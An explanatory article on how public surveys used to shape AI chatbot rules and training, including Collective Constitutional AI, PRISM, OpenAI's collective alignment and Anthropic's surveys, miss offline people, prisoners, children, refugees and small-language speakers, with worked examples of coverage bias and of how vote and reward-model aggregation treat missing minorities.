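# Offline people, prisoners, children and other hard-to-survey groups in AI value elicitation

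## What is AI value elicitation, and how can it miss people?

AI value elicitation means asking people how an AI system should behave so that their answers can shape its rules or training. Companies that build chatbots must settle many questions that people disagree about, such as how a chatbot should talk about politics, what sexual content it may write and when it should refuse a request. Company staff have mostly settled these questions themselves, and the public seems uneasy about that. In a survey by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, only 15% of Americans said they trust AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI.

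Some developers and research groups have therefore begun to ask the public such questions and turn the answers into written rules or training data. Like other surveys, these exercises can easily miss some people, including prisoners, children, refugees, speakers of small languages and people without an internet connection.

### From public answers to model behaviour

Participants usually either vote on statements or rank a model's replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) asked US adults to write short statements about how a chatbot should behave and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other participants' statements. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four candidate replies to a prompt and explained their ranking. Voting gives researchers ready-made principles, though these are often abstract. Rankings are judgements about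 concrete cases, so someone has to infer the general rule behind them.

The researchers next combine the answers. Huang and colleagues removed duplicate, nonsensical and off-topic statements, which left 275, and scored each one by group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and the score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

GAC(statement) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B) × …

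Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. If 90% of each group agree that the AI should be polite, overall agreement is 90% and the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 95% of group A but only 50% of group B agree that the AI should avoid religion, overall agreement is slightly higher, at 90.5%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The cut-off in the actual exercise was 0.723, so only the politeness rule would enter the constitution.

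Votes can also be counted in other ways. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values, and notes that the procedure of Huang and colleagues offers no formal guarantees. Different voting rules can elect different winners from the same ballots, but none can count the views of people who did not vote. The opinion groups in the formula above include only voters, so a community that did not take part cannot lower a score.

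Developers can put the combined result into a constitution, a written list of principles that they train the model to follow. Huang and colleagues reworded the winning statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges candidate replies against such instructions and those judgements are used in further training. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. Changing the constitution therefore changed the model's behaviour, although the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution.

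Companies can also use public answers to amend an existing document. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In its 2025 exercise, a reasoning model ranked the same four replies that participants ranked, but according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, researchers and AI models drafted amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers made the decisions, adopting some amendments, deferring others and setting the rest aside.

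Developers can also skip the written rules and train on people's preferences directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tries to make the raters resemble US adults through sortition, the selection of a panel by lot. It then grades the resulting models against the public constitution from Huang and colleagues, so anyone who was absent from that earlier exercise had no say in the grading standard.

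### One respondent's path through a survey

In survey methodology, "error" means any departure from the true value for the population, even if nobody made a mistake. In *Survey Methodology*, Groves, Fowler and colleagues (2009) follow a survey from the population to the final estimate and name the error that can enter at each step, a framework survey researchers call total survey error. It applies, for example, to a 70-year-old woman in rural Ohio who has firm views on what a chatbot should tell people about their health.

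If the developer defines the target population, the people whose views it claims to describe, as all US adults, she belongs to it but her 15-year-old grandson does not. Leaving him out creates no survey error, because the developer never claimed to describe his views. A survey can therefore have a low error because its target population is narrow, and statistics can't settle whether that population should have been wider.

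The developer then needs a sampling frame, the list or procedure it uses to draw respondents. Many online surveys use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take paid surveys. If the woman has no internet connection, she is not in the pool and cannot be selected, a problem called coverage error. A screening question can have the same effect. For example, Huang and colleagues turned away people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter produced poor data.

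Suppose she is on the panel, but the survey firm draws 1,000 members to invite and she isn't one of them. This is sampling error, the only kind of error that the usual margin of error measures. Statisticians can calculate its likely size if every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the firm does invite her and she ignores the message, this can lead to nonresponse error if people who ignore such messages think differently from people who answer.

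Even when people answer, their answers can be misleading. Someone asked whether an AI should "respect autonomy" may agree without ever having thought about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies to AI a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. If such answers depend on wording and context, a different procedure would yield a different constitution from the same people. Survey researchers use the term "measurement error" for the gap between what respondents think and what they report.

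Moderators may then delete or reword her statement, and researchers may merge it with similar ones, which can introduce processing error. Huang and colleagues dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. They had several people merge statements independently, to limit the influence of any one person's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take its final proposals back to participants, so it may have misunderstood what they wanted. Analysts may also count some respondents more than others to match known population shares, and this weighting can introduce adjustment error.

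*Total survey error*, a review of the framework of the same name, calls the framework the central organising structure of survey methodology but acknowledges that most surveys never estimate all the components of error, because doing so takes too much work. According to the review, the framework's lasting value is at the design stage, when a team can still decide which errors to spend money on reducing. AI developers can polish the wording of their questions for months and still miss the woman in Ohio because their sampling frame, the list from which they draw respondents, leaves her out.

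### The coverage bias formula

Coverage error has an exact formula. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives it for web surveys, which leave out everyone without internet access:

coverage bias = (share of the population missing) × (average among covered people − average among missing people)

The formula follows because the true average is a weighted average of the two groups' averages. Suppose 10% of a population is offline, and 60% of online people and 40% of offline people favour a certain rule for chatbots. True support is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58%, but a perfect online survey would find 60%. This 2-point error is 10% of the 20-point difference between the groups.

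The bias disappears if nobody is missing or if the missing people hold the same views as everyone else. It is also small when the missing group is small. If a group makes up 1% of the population and differs from everyone else by 20 points, leaving it out moves the population average by only 0.2 points. But anyone who takes the survey's 60% as a description of the missing group is still wrong by 20 points, and that is the relevant error for a developer that wants to know how a chatbot should treat prisoners.

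The difference between the groups also changes with the question, so coverage bias can vary within a single survey. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) used face-to-face surveys from 2010 to 2019, which included people with and without internet access, and compared each average for all respondents with the average for internet users alone. The bias was larger for age, education and life satisfaction, and negligible for some other variables. This check requires a survey that includes offline people, because a web survey alone has no data on how the people it misses differ.

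Gaia and colleagues found that the bias shrank over the decade for most variables as more people went online. But the people who remain offline may become more unusual as their number falls, a possibility Bethlehem had already raised. If the offline share drops from 20% to 10% while the difference in views grows from 10 to 20 points, the bias stays at 2 points. The offline share is also much larger worldwide than in Europe. Gaia and colleagues cite World Bank figures showing 63% internet coverage in 2021, so a global web survey that year would have missed more than a third of people.

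### Why a larger sample does not help

The coverage bias formula does not include the number of respondents. *Methodological Background* (2013), a supplement to a study of telephone surveys in Europe, quotes a definition by Groves that explains why people missing from the sampling frame remain unmeasured even if researchers interview everyone on it. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, but interviewing more Claude users would still have left out people who do not use Claude.

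A larger sample can make matters worse, because it makes a wrong answer look more certain. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 online people gives about 60% with a margin of error of 3 points, so the range includes the true value of 58%. With 100,000 respondents, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points and the range no longer includes the true value.

Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official vaccination counts. One drew about 250,000 responses a week from active Facebook users, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel with about 1,000 responses per round was off by roughly 4 points.

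To explain the gap, Bradley and colleagues split the error of any survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ measures how much people differ. ρ is the correlation between whether a person answers and what that person would say. In a simple random sample, ρ stays close to zero because who answers depends only on chance. Suppose one person in a thousand answers a survey and ρ is just 0.01. The error is then about 0.32σ, the same as expected from a simple random sample of ten people. By this kind of calculation, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April 2021 were only as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

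Coverage was only part of the problem there, because ρ also reflects who chose to answer. The tablets that the small panel gave to members without home internet don't explain much of its accuracy either. Those members made up about 1% of its respondents, and by the coverage formula a group that size can shift a percentage by at most one point. Recruiting from a list of postal addresses, rather than from the users of one website, probably mattered more.

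Organised groups can also flood open votes. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch book prize that the public decided by voting on a website. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that was not among the nominees, after Bible societies, a broadcaster and a newspaper campaigned for it.

### Who is hard to survey, and at which step

Adding more respondents of the same kind does not make up for missing people, so a survey team needs to know where it loses them. *Defining hard-to-survey populations* (2014), the opening chapter of the handbook *Hard-to-Survey Populations* by Tourangeau, Edwards and colleagues, sorts the difficulties by the step at which they arise. Some people are hard to sample because no usable list includes them. Others are hard to identify as members of the group, such as undocumented migrants who report legal residence, an example given by NORC, a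 US survey organisation. People can also be hard to find or contact, as homeless people often are, or hard to persuade, such as political dissidents, an example from UNFPA, the United Nations population agency. Some are willing to take part but hard to interview, for example because of a disability or a language barrier.

Difficulty sampling a group mostly causes coverage error, and difficulty contacting or persuading its members causes nonresponse. A difficult interview can produce no answer or a poor one. The groups most at risk in AI value elicitation fit the scheme roughly as follows.

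| Group | Main difficulty | Further difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Offline people | Sampling: web panels do not include them | Contact, if invitations go out by email; interview, if the form is online |
| Prisoners | Sampling: household surveys leave out institutions | Contact, because the prison controls access; persuasion, if they fear that staff will see the answers |
| Children | Sampling: adult panels do not admit them | Persuasion, because a parent usually has to agree as well; interview, because they need simpler questions |
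| Refugees | Contact: many move often or live in temporary housing | Sampling, identification, persuasion and interview |
| Speakers of small languages | Interview: few questionnaires exist in their language | Identification, because many population lists do not record language |

Whether a group is hard to survey depends on the method as much as on the people. A web panel can't reach people without internet access, but they are easy to sample from a list of addresses. Household surveys miss prisoners, but every prison keeps a complete list of its inmates.

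One person can also belong in several rows. For example, a 15-year-old boy from Eritrea might speak Bilen, a language with few speakers, and live in a reception centre in Italy without reliable internet. Web panels and household samples would both miss him, and he may have moved before an interviewer arrives. His guardian would have to consent, and he may worry that his answers will affect his asylum claim. If he agrees, someone would still have to translate the questions. If half of the people in his position got past each of four such barriers, one in sixteen would end up in the data. Removing one barrier entirely would raise that to only one in eight.

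Still, survey researchers do reach people like him. According to the preface of *Hard-to-Survey Populations*, they now survey war refugees, homeless people and people with serious disabilities, though such surveys may once have seemed impossible and are not yet routine.

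## Who has been asked so far, and who was left out?

Since 2023, AI developers and research groups have asked more than 140,000 people questions about AI. All the large exercises took place online, so people without an internet connection could not take part.

People can be missing from the data for reasons other than being offline. Organisers sometimes exclude a group deliberately, for example by setting a minimum age. In other cases they would accept anyone, but few members of the group belong to the panel or website that supplies the participants. Unplanned problems, such as a shortage of respondents in one state, can also leave people out. It helps to distinguish these causes because their remedies differ. Organisers can reverse a decision to exclude a group, but to reach people who aren't on their panel, they have to find and pay for another way of recruiting.

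### Exclusions by design

The most far-reaching decision was probably Huang and colleagues' screening test. They hired the survey company PureSpectrum to find 1,002 US adults whose ages, genders, incomes and locations matched those of the adult population. Candidates first answered two multiple-choice questions, one about topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one about news articles they had read in the past four months. Each list included generative AI among options such as TikTok, food and music. According to the paper's appendix, only people who chose generative AI both times received an invitation, although the main text reads as if choosing it once was enough.

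The researchers used this filter because other attempts to explain the topic had not stopped spam-like submissions in their pilots. They assumed it would not bias the sample too much, because a Pew Research Center poll in March 2023 had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the same poll implies that 42% had not. Many of the 58% would probably have failed the test too, since it required people to have both read about ChatGPT and discussed it recently. If the filter removed half of US adults, and support for some rule differed by 10 points between the two halves, the coverage formula gives a bias of 5 points.

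Matching a sample to the population's demographics does not make it representative. If a quota calls for 200 people over 65, the survey company fills it with people who read about ChatGPT and talk about it with their families. The sample then has the right number of older people, but they are not typical of their age group.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did without such a filter in *The PRISM Alignment Project*. They asked 1,500 people to describe in their own words how an AI should behave, and then to chat with language models and rate the replies. Everyone first received a short introduction to language models, and 10% of the participants had not been familiar with such models at all. The tasks differ, so an introduction might not have been enough to make the pilots by Huang and colleagues work. But for communities with little exposure to generative AI, Huang and colleagues recommend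 more teaching and more time for deliberation, in a process adapted to the local language and culture.

Language requirements also exclude people by design. All PRISM participants had to speak English. In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study, about 1,000 people in 19 countries had to be able to read English, although they could explain their rankings in their native language. That option helps people who read English well but write it slowly, but not people who cannot read it. OpenAI acknowledges that the reading requirement and its other criteria introduced selection bias.

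In countries where few people speak English, those who do are probably better educated than average, and education seems to affect what people want from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 written PRISM answers by the values they mention. Participants with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. The analysis was exploratory, and people wrote only about 40 words each, so someone who did not mention politeness may still want it. Even so, an English-only sample could easily give too much weight to truthfulness and too little to politeness.

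Age limits are the most direct form of exclusion. Huang and colleagues accepted only adults, as did Kirk and colleagues. Anthropic (2026) included people as young as 16 in its Public Record survey, a large poll of Americans.

### Limits of the recruitment channel

Kirk and colleagues wanted participants from every region of the world but had to recruit them through Prolific, a website whose members are paid to take part in online studies. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Outside the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific's members were concentrated in Europe and North America. The researchers therefore set up a separate study for each of the 33 other countries with at least one eligible member, and divided the participant places so that each region had roughly the same number.

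Despite its careful design, PRISM could recruit only where Prolific had members. Of the participants from the Middle East, 94% were from Israel. Participants were born in 75 countries, but that number overstates the sample's reach, because someone born in Nigeria may have lived in London for decades. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale count participants from only one African country and two South American ones, and consider the sample "far from enough" to represent the world.

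Prolific could also supply samples for the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues do not claim these samples are fully representative, because they are small and come from a restricted pool of digital workers. Including them skewed the dataset towards two countries that AI research already over-represents.

In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), most of the teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, because most available platforms did not reach them. When teams did reach participants outside rich countries, their tools sometimes worked poorly in local languages.

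Some of the teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI gives no figure for the difference, but optimism went together with more enthusiasm for the way AI models behave, so an online survey may make a company's existing rules look more popular than they are. This is a reason for caution about the 80% agreement between participants' rankings and the Model Spec in OpenAI's later study, though nobody has measured how much of that agreement comes from optimism.

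Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call finding more representative samples "relatively straightforward" compared with deciding what an AI should be aligned to. That may be fair if the missing people belong to another online panel, but the grant teams' experience suggests that it is much harder to find people who aren't on any panel.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* is the most ambitious attempt at a worldwide sample. The organisation, which also helped run Collective Constitutional AI, works with Prolific and with Remesh, a platform for large online discussions. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes discussing questions about AI and responding to each other's views. The six dialogues held in 2025 drew more than 10,000 people from over 70 countries.

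The Collective Intelligence Project's review of that year, *Democracy and AI*, describes the dialogues as the world's "most representative signal" of what people want from AI. This may well be true, but the other sources are not very representative. The organisers use stratified sampling, dividing the population into groups and recruiting from each one. This can stop a single country or age group from dominating the results, but it only selects among people the recruiters can reach. The organisers plan to expand to more places in the Global South in 2026, and to question the same people repeatedly.

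Recruiting through other channels can bring in different people. In India, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country for small digital tasks. Karya's workers helped to produce more than 25,000 questions for AI systems in 11 languages, on health, farming, education and law, and judged the replies on qualities such as accuracy, safety and usefulness. This was mainly a test of existing systems rather than a survey about how AI should behave, but a value-elicitation project could recruit in the same way and include people who don't speak English.

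### AI users and the wider public

Anthropic's interviews of December 2025 covered many languages but recruited only people with Claude.ai accounts. Over one week, the company invited all account holders to talk to a version of Claude that acted as an interviewer, and 80,508 people did so, in 70 languages. Nearly half were in North America (about 23,000) or Western Europe (about 15,000). About 2,000 were in Sub-Saharan Africa, roughly as many as in Oceania, which has far fewer people.

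Some interviewees belonged to groups that surveys struggle to reach. One American was living in a homeless shelter, and a Ukrainian office worker who cannot speak had built a text-to-speech tool with Claude's help. But these two cannot represent homeless or disabled people in general, since both already used AI and had found it helpful. Anthropic notes that Claude users probably lean towards early adopters excited about new technology.

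It is also hard to check who is missing from these interviews. In a companion report on the economy, Anthropic explains that Claude inferred attributes such as occupation from what people mentioned in passing, so researchers have no answers to standard questions about occupation to compare with population data. Other Anthropic studies have also been limited in whom they asked. An earlier trial of the same interviewer involved 1,250 professionals, and the newer Anthropic Economic Index Survey again asks Claude users.

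The Public Record survey was meant to reach people who do not use AI. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans from its online panel. Because the sample included both users and non-users, Anthropic could compare them, and the differences were large:

| Worry about AI | People who use AI at work every day | People who do not use AI | All respondents |
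|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 54% | 70% | 64% |
| Dependency, meaning that people can no longer think for themselves | 46% | 62% | 56% |

If Anthropic had asked only people who use AI at work every day, it would have underestimated both worries by 10 points.

Education does not seem to explain why the heaviest users worry less about jobs. They are more likely than other Americans to have a college degree, and people with postgraduate degrees worried almost 10 points more about job loss than people with at most a high school education. Based on education alone, heavy users should worry more. But they also tend to be young, male and urban, which could account for part of the gap.

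Anthropic suggests that people may become less afraid of AI as they learn to work with it and see its limitations. It also suggests that early adopters may simply have a different outlook. If experience reduces fear, non-users may worry less once they start using AI. But surveys of users will keep missing more worried people if the difference is one of outlook. In either case, a survey of current users understates how worried the public is now.

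About 6% of Americans used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. Among these heavy users, 74% wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public, and their views on eight specific policy areas were nearly the same as everyone else's. But they trusted AI companies more and were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. A survey of heavy users would therefore measure public support for privacy rules roughly correctly but understate support for a pause.

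None of these questions was about how a chatbot should answer, so a developer cannot use the gaps to estimate how much its constitution would change if non-users helped to write it. The two Anthropic projects also can't be compared directly, because they measured worry differently. In the interviews, 22% of people brought up concerns about jobs and the economy in conversation. The figure in the Public Record was 64%, but its respondents went through a list of 20 possible harms and counted as worried even if they were only somewhat worried.

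The Public Record also excludes people who don't use the internet. Its summary describes the survey as nationally representative, but its appendix defines the population as internet users aged 16 and over. Anthropic weighted the answers to match all US residents of that age by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. It did not weight by internet access, so the answers of pensioners with YouGov accounts stand in for those of pensioners who have never been online.

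### Exclusions by accident

Organisers can balance a sample only on traits that someone has recorded. Huang and colleagues could not set a quota for race because PureSpectrum's demographic tools did not allow it, so their sample may have had too few or too many Black or Hispanic Americans. They also chose not to break down the answers by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that the results represented particular groups. As a result, their analysis would not have shown whether a particular group disagreed with the final constitution. By contrast, when the Collective Intelligence Project wanted to define political bias in AI, it brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives.

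Recruitment can also fall short of the plan. Anthropic aimed for about 1,000 respondents in most states but recruited only 232 in Alaska. Kirk and colleagues found after collecting their data that their British and American samples did not quite match recent census figures, and they could only partly correct the difference.

People who take part can still have their answers removed when researchers clean the data. Huang and colleagues rewrote badly phrased statements where they could and removed those they couldn't understand. They also required people to vote on up to 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense but took slow readers longer. Researchers need to remove unusable answers, but people who find writing difficult, for example because of a learning disability or little schooling, probably lose more of their contributions this way, even though nobody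 intended to exclude them.

### New studies with old samples

Some work published in 2026 relies on people who had already taken part in an earlier study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria for good replies from OpenAI's 2025 study. Participants had rated ready-made criteria and could add their own, such as "Give a factual reply only". The dataset therefore leaves out the same people as the earlier study. The researchers warn that recruitment channels, eligibility rules and people's choice to take part all shaped the results.

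A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen because participants rated them highly and because they do not conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this selection often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants, so a minority's criteria can be dropped even if its members were included in the sample. Anyone who uses the data can avoid this by choosing the full version, which keeps the conflicting views.

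Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria apply to other people. They showed new replies to 685 of the original participants and to 297 newcomers from 31 countries. Both groups preferred the reply with the higher score a little more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore somewhat predict what newcomers want, but the test cannot show whether the criteria also suit people recruiters did not reach.

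Reusing a sample also means relying on old opinions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale published their analysis in June 2026, but the PRISM participants gave their answers in November and December 2023, when many people had just begun using chatbots. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. Truthfulness may have ranked so high partly because chatbots were notorious for making false statements at the time. Several of the OpenAI-funded teams found that public views on AI changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

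The table below compares the main exercises. The last column omits offline people because they are missing from every exercise. None of the organisers recruited through prisons, care homes, schools or refugee centres.

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Recruitment | Who could take part | Who had little or no chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues | Published 2024 | 1,002 | PureSpectrum, with quotas for age, gender, income and location | US adults who had recently read about and discussed generative AI | People new to generative AI; under-18s |
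| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | November to December 2023 | 1,500 | Prolific, with census-matched samples in two countries | English speakers over 18 | People who speak no English; most of Africa, Asia and South America |
| Collective alignment, OpenAI | Published August 2025 | About 1,000 | Volunteers in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | People who read English | People who cannot read English; residents of other countries |
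| CoVal follow-up, Hitzig and colleagues | Published January 2026 | 982 | 685 earlier participants and 297 newcomers | Earlier participants, and newcomers from 31 countries | Largely the same groups as in the 2025 study |
| Global Dialogues, Collective Intelligence Project | 2025 | Over 10,000 in six dialogues | Prolific, with stratified sampling | People in more than 70 countries, with AI translation | People whom online recruiters do not reach |
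| Claude interviews, Anthropic | One week in December 2025 | 80,508 | Invitation to all Claude.ai users | Account holders, who answered in 70 languages | Everyone who does not use Claude |
| Public Record, Anthropic | November to December 2025 | 51,993 | YouGov's online panel, with quotas in each state | US internet users aged 16 and over | Under-16s; people who do not join online panels |

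## How does a missing group change the rules that come out?

Suppose 10% of a population had no chance to take part in a survey about chatbot rules, and these people disagree with everyone else. Whether leaving them out changes which rules win depends largely on how the researchers combine the answers. Some methods give a small group almost no influence, while others let it block a rule.

### Votes, averages and reward models

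In a majority vote, a missing minority can change the outcome only if the result is close. Suppose a tenth of the population is missing and 60% of participants support a rule. At least 54% of the whole population then supports it, even if every missing person is opposed. The missing tenth could overturn the result only if support among participants was below about 56%. Above that level, the result is robust to their absence because they would have been outvoted anyway.

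Close votes may be common, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, in two datasets of human ratings, removing the raters who answered most inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were not a social group, but the result shows how easily a majority can depend on whose ratings are included.

Average ratings also reflect how strongly people feel. If the missing 10% would rate a reply 30 points lower than everyone else on a 100-point scale, leaving them out raises the reply's average by 3 points, by the coverage formula. The reply could then beat a rival that the full population would rate 2 points higher.

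In RLHF, a reward model gives each reply a score, r, based on people's comparisons. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%. The formula allows only one score per reply, so when raters disagree, the fitted scores are a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, with unlimited data, this compromise ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that counts how often each option beats the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models learn from few comparisons and must generalise to new prompts, so they only approximate the rule.

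Suppose 60 people rank three replies A, B, C, another 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone compares every pair. Reply A wins 60 comparisons against B and 60 against C, 120 in total. Reply B wins 40 against A and 100 against C, 140 in total. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people prefer A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes the same kind of conflict with the majority in linear reward models, which are a simple type of reward model.

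If half of the 40 people are missing, A still wins 120 comparisons but B wins only 100, so the reward model now scores A higher. A majority vote would choose A in both cases. A pooled reward model can give a minority more influence than a majority vote does, but is also more sensitive to who is missing.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a group's share of the data shrinks. They had the language model GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes, fitted one reward model to all the answers, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices correctly.

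| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At 2:1, the reward model was already no better than a coin toss for the minority, and most of the loss in accuracy happened between 1:1 and 2:1. This suggests that recruiting a handful of people from a missing group does little for that group if their answers are pooled with everyone else's. However, the raters were simulated, and the researchers chose groups whose tastes conflicted, while the tastes of real groups usually overlap more.

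### How Collective Constitutional AI chose its rules

Group-aware consensus gives small groups more power, provided the software recognises them as groups. Huang and colleagues used Polis, a program for large online consultations whose method Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe. The selection worked as follows:

1. Polis puts the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. "Agree" counts as +1, "pass" as 0 and "disagree" as −1. Nobody has to vote on everything, so the program fills each gap with the statement's average, and it drops people who cast fewer than seven votes.
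2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, using the two directions along which votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It tries splitting the map into two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that separates people best. Here that number was two.
4. For each cluster, it estimates the rate of agreement with a statement as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), so a statement without votes starts at one half. A pass lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does. The program then multiplies the clusters' rates.
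5. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This produced the cut-off of 0.723.

The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements got in.

Whether adding a missing group removes a statement from the rules can depend on how the program clusters the group's members. Suppose there are two clusters, and 90% of one and 85% of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, and it passes. Then a missing group joins the vote, and only 40% of its members agree. If the group forms a third cluster, the score falls to 0.765 × 0.40 = 0.306, and the statement fails. But if the program puts the group in the second cluster, where it makes up a tenth of the members, that cluster's agreement rate only falls to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.805. The score is then 0.90 × 0.805 =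 0.7245, and the statement still passes.

A third cluster also lowers the score of every other statement. A statement with 90% agreement in each cluster drops from 0.81 to 0.729. Because Huang and colleagues were selecting a fixed number of statements, their cut-off would have dropped too, so a statement's rank matters more than its score. If another statement had 85% and 80% agreement in the first two clusters, it would have scored 0.68 and might have missed the original cut-off. With 80% agreement in the third cluster, its score would fall to 0.544, but it would overtake the statement at 0.306. The ranking would stay the same if the third cluster agreed with all statements equally.

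Small groups may struggle to get their own cluster, because the map shows only the two main lines of disagreement. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis consultations and found that about three quarters of those with a recorded number of clusters had two. The number of clusters can also depend on the software's design, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the clusters from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 consultations and rose in 33 of those 42. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. Developers could repeat the calculation with different numbers of clusters and check which rules still come out.

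Having its own cluster helps a group block rules but not pass them. If 95% of prisoners and 60% of each of two other clusters agree with a rule, its score is only 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.342. In the actual exercise, a statement that put the common good before individual rights failed for lack of agreement across the clusters, and so did one that put individual liberty before collective welfare.

Missing people also can't propose rules. The public's constitution favours replies that are accessible to people with disabilities, a principle that Anthropic's own constitution lacked. This principle came from three similar statements, and none of the 21 examples the researchers supplied at the start mentioned disability. If the people who wrote those three statements had been missing, there might have been no statement about disability to vote on. The resulting model showed a comparatively large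 drop in disability bias, which Huang and colleagues think this principle may explain.

Anthropic's constitution included a preference for replies that would be "unobjectionable if shared with children". The public's constitution, which only adults helped to write, has no close equivalent, and nobody knows whether children would have asked for one.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a method that gives small groups even more power. An algorithm sorts raters into groups by their preferences and fits a separate reward model to each group. Training then repeatedly improves the chatbot for whichever group is currently least satisfied. In one test, the resulting chatbot beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model won 56% and 52%, even though both groups had contributed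 equally.

The sorting task was easy because each group supplied 30 of the 60 simulated raters. The algorithm might not find a group that makes up only a tenth of the raters, and it can't find one that is absent. This method therefore protects the worst-off group in the data, which may not be the worst-off group in the population.

| Method | When a missing minority changes the result | Influence of a small group that takes part |
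|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The vote is close | Very little |
| Average rating | The group's share times its difference from others exceeds the gap between two options | Depends on its size and how strongly it feels |
| Pooled reward model | Its comparisons would change which option wins most often | Depends on its size and how it ranks all the options |
| Group-aware consensus | Its votes would change which statements rank highest | Large if it forms its own cluster, otherwise small |
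| Protecting the worst-off group | It would have been the least satisfied group | Decisive while it is worst off |

### PRISM's sampling experiment

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM data to test the effect of leaving people out. They took small samples of participants and had each sample choose one of 21 language models for everybody, by picking the model its members had rated highest on average. They then measured other people's satisfaction with that model by its average rating and by how often people chose its reply from a set of up to four.

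The study compared seven ways of drawing the sample. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a sample matched to the census. The other three drew 100 people from only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. The researchers repeated each draw many times and looked at the results for the whole population, people who were not male, people who were not white, and people under 45.

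Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Sampling from a single group also tended to leave everyone outside that group less satisfied. In the US data, for example, all-male samples produced worse results for the whole population than mixed samples of the same size.

All-white samples produced slightly better results than mixed samples for the US population on average, but worse results for people who were not white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction, without separate figures for non-white people, would miss this harm and could conclude that leaving them out had improved the chatbot.

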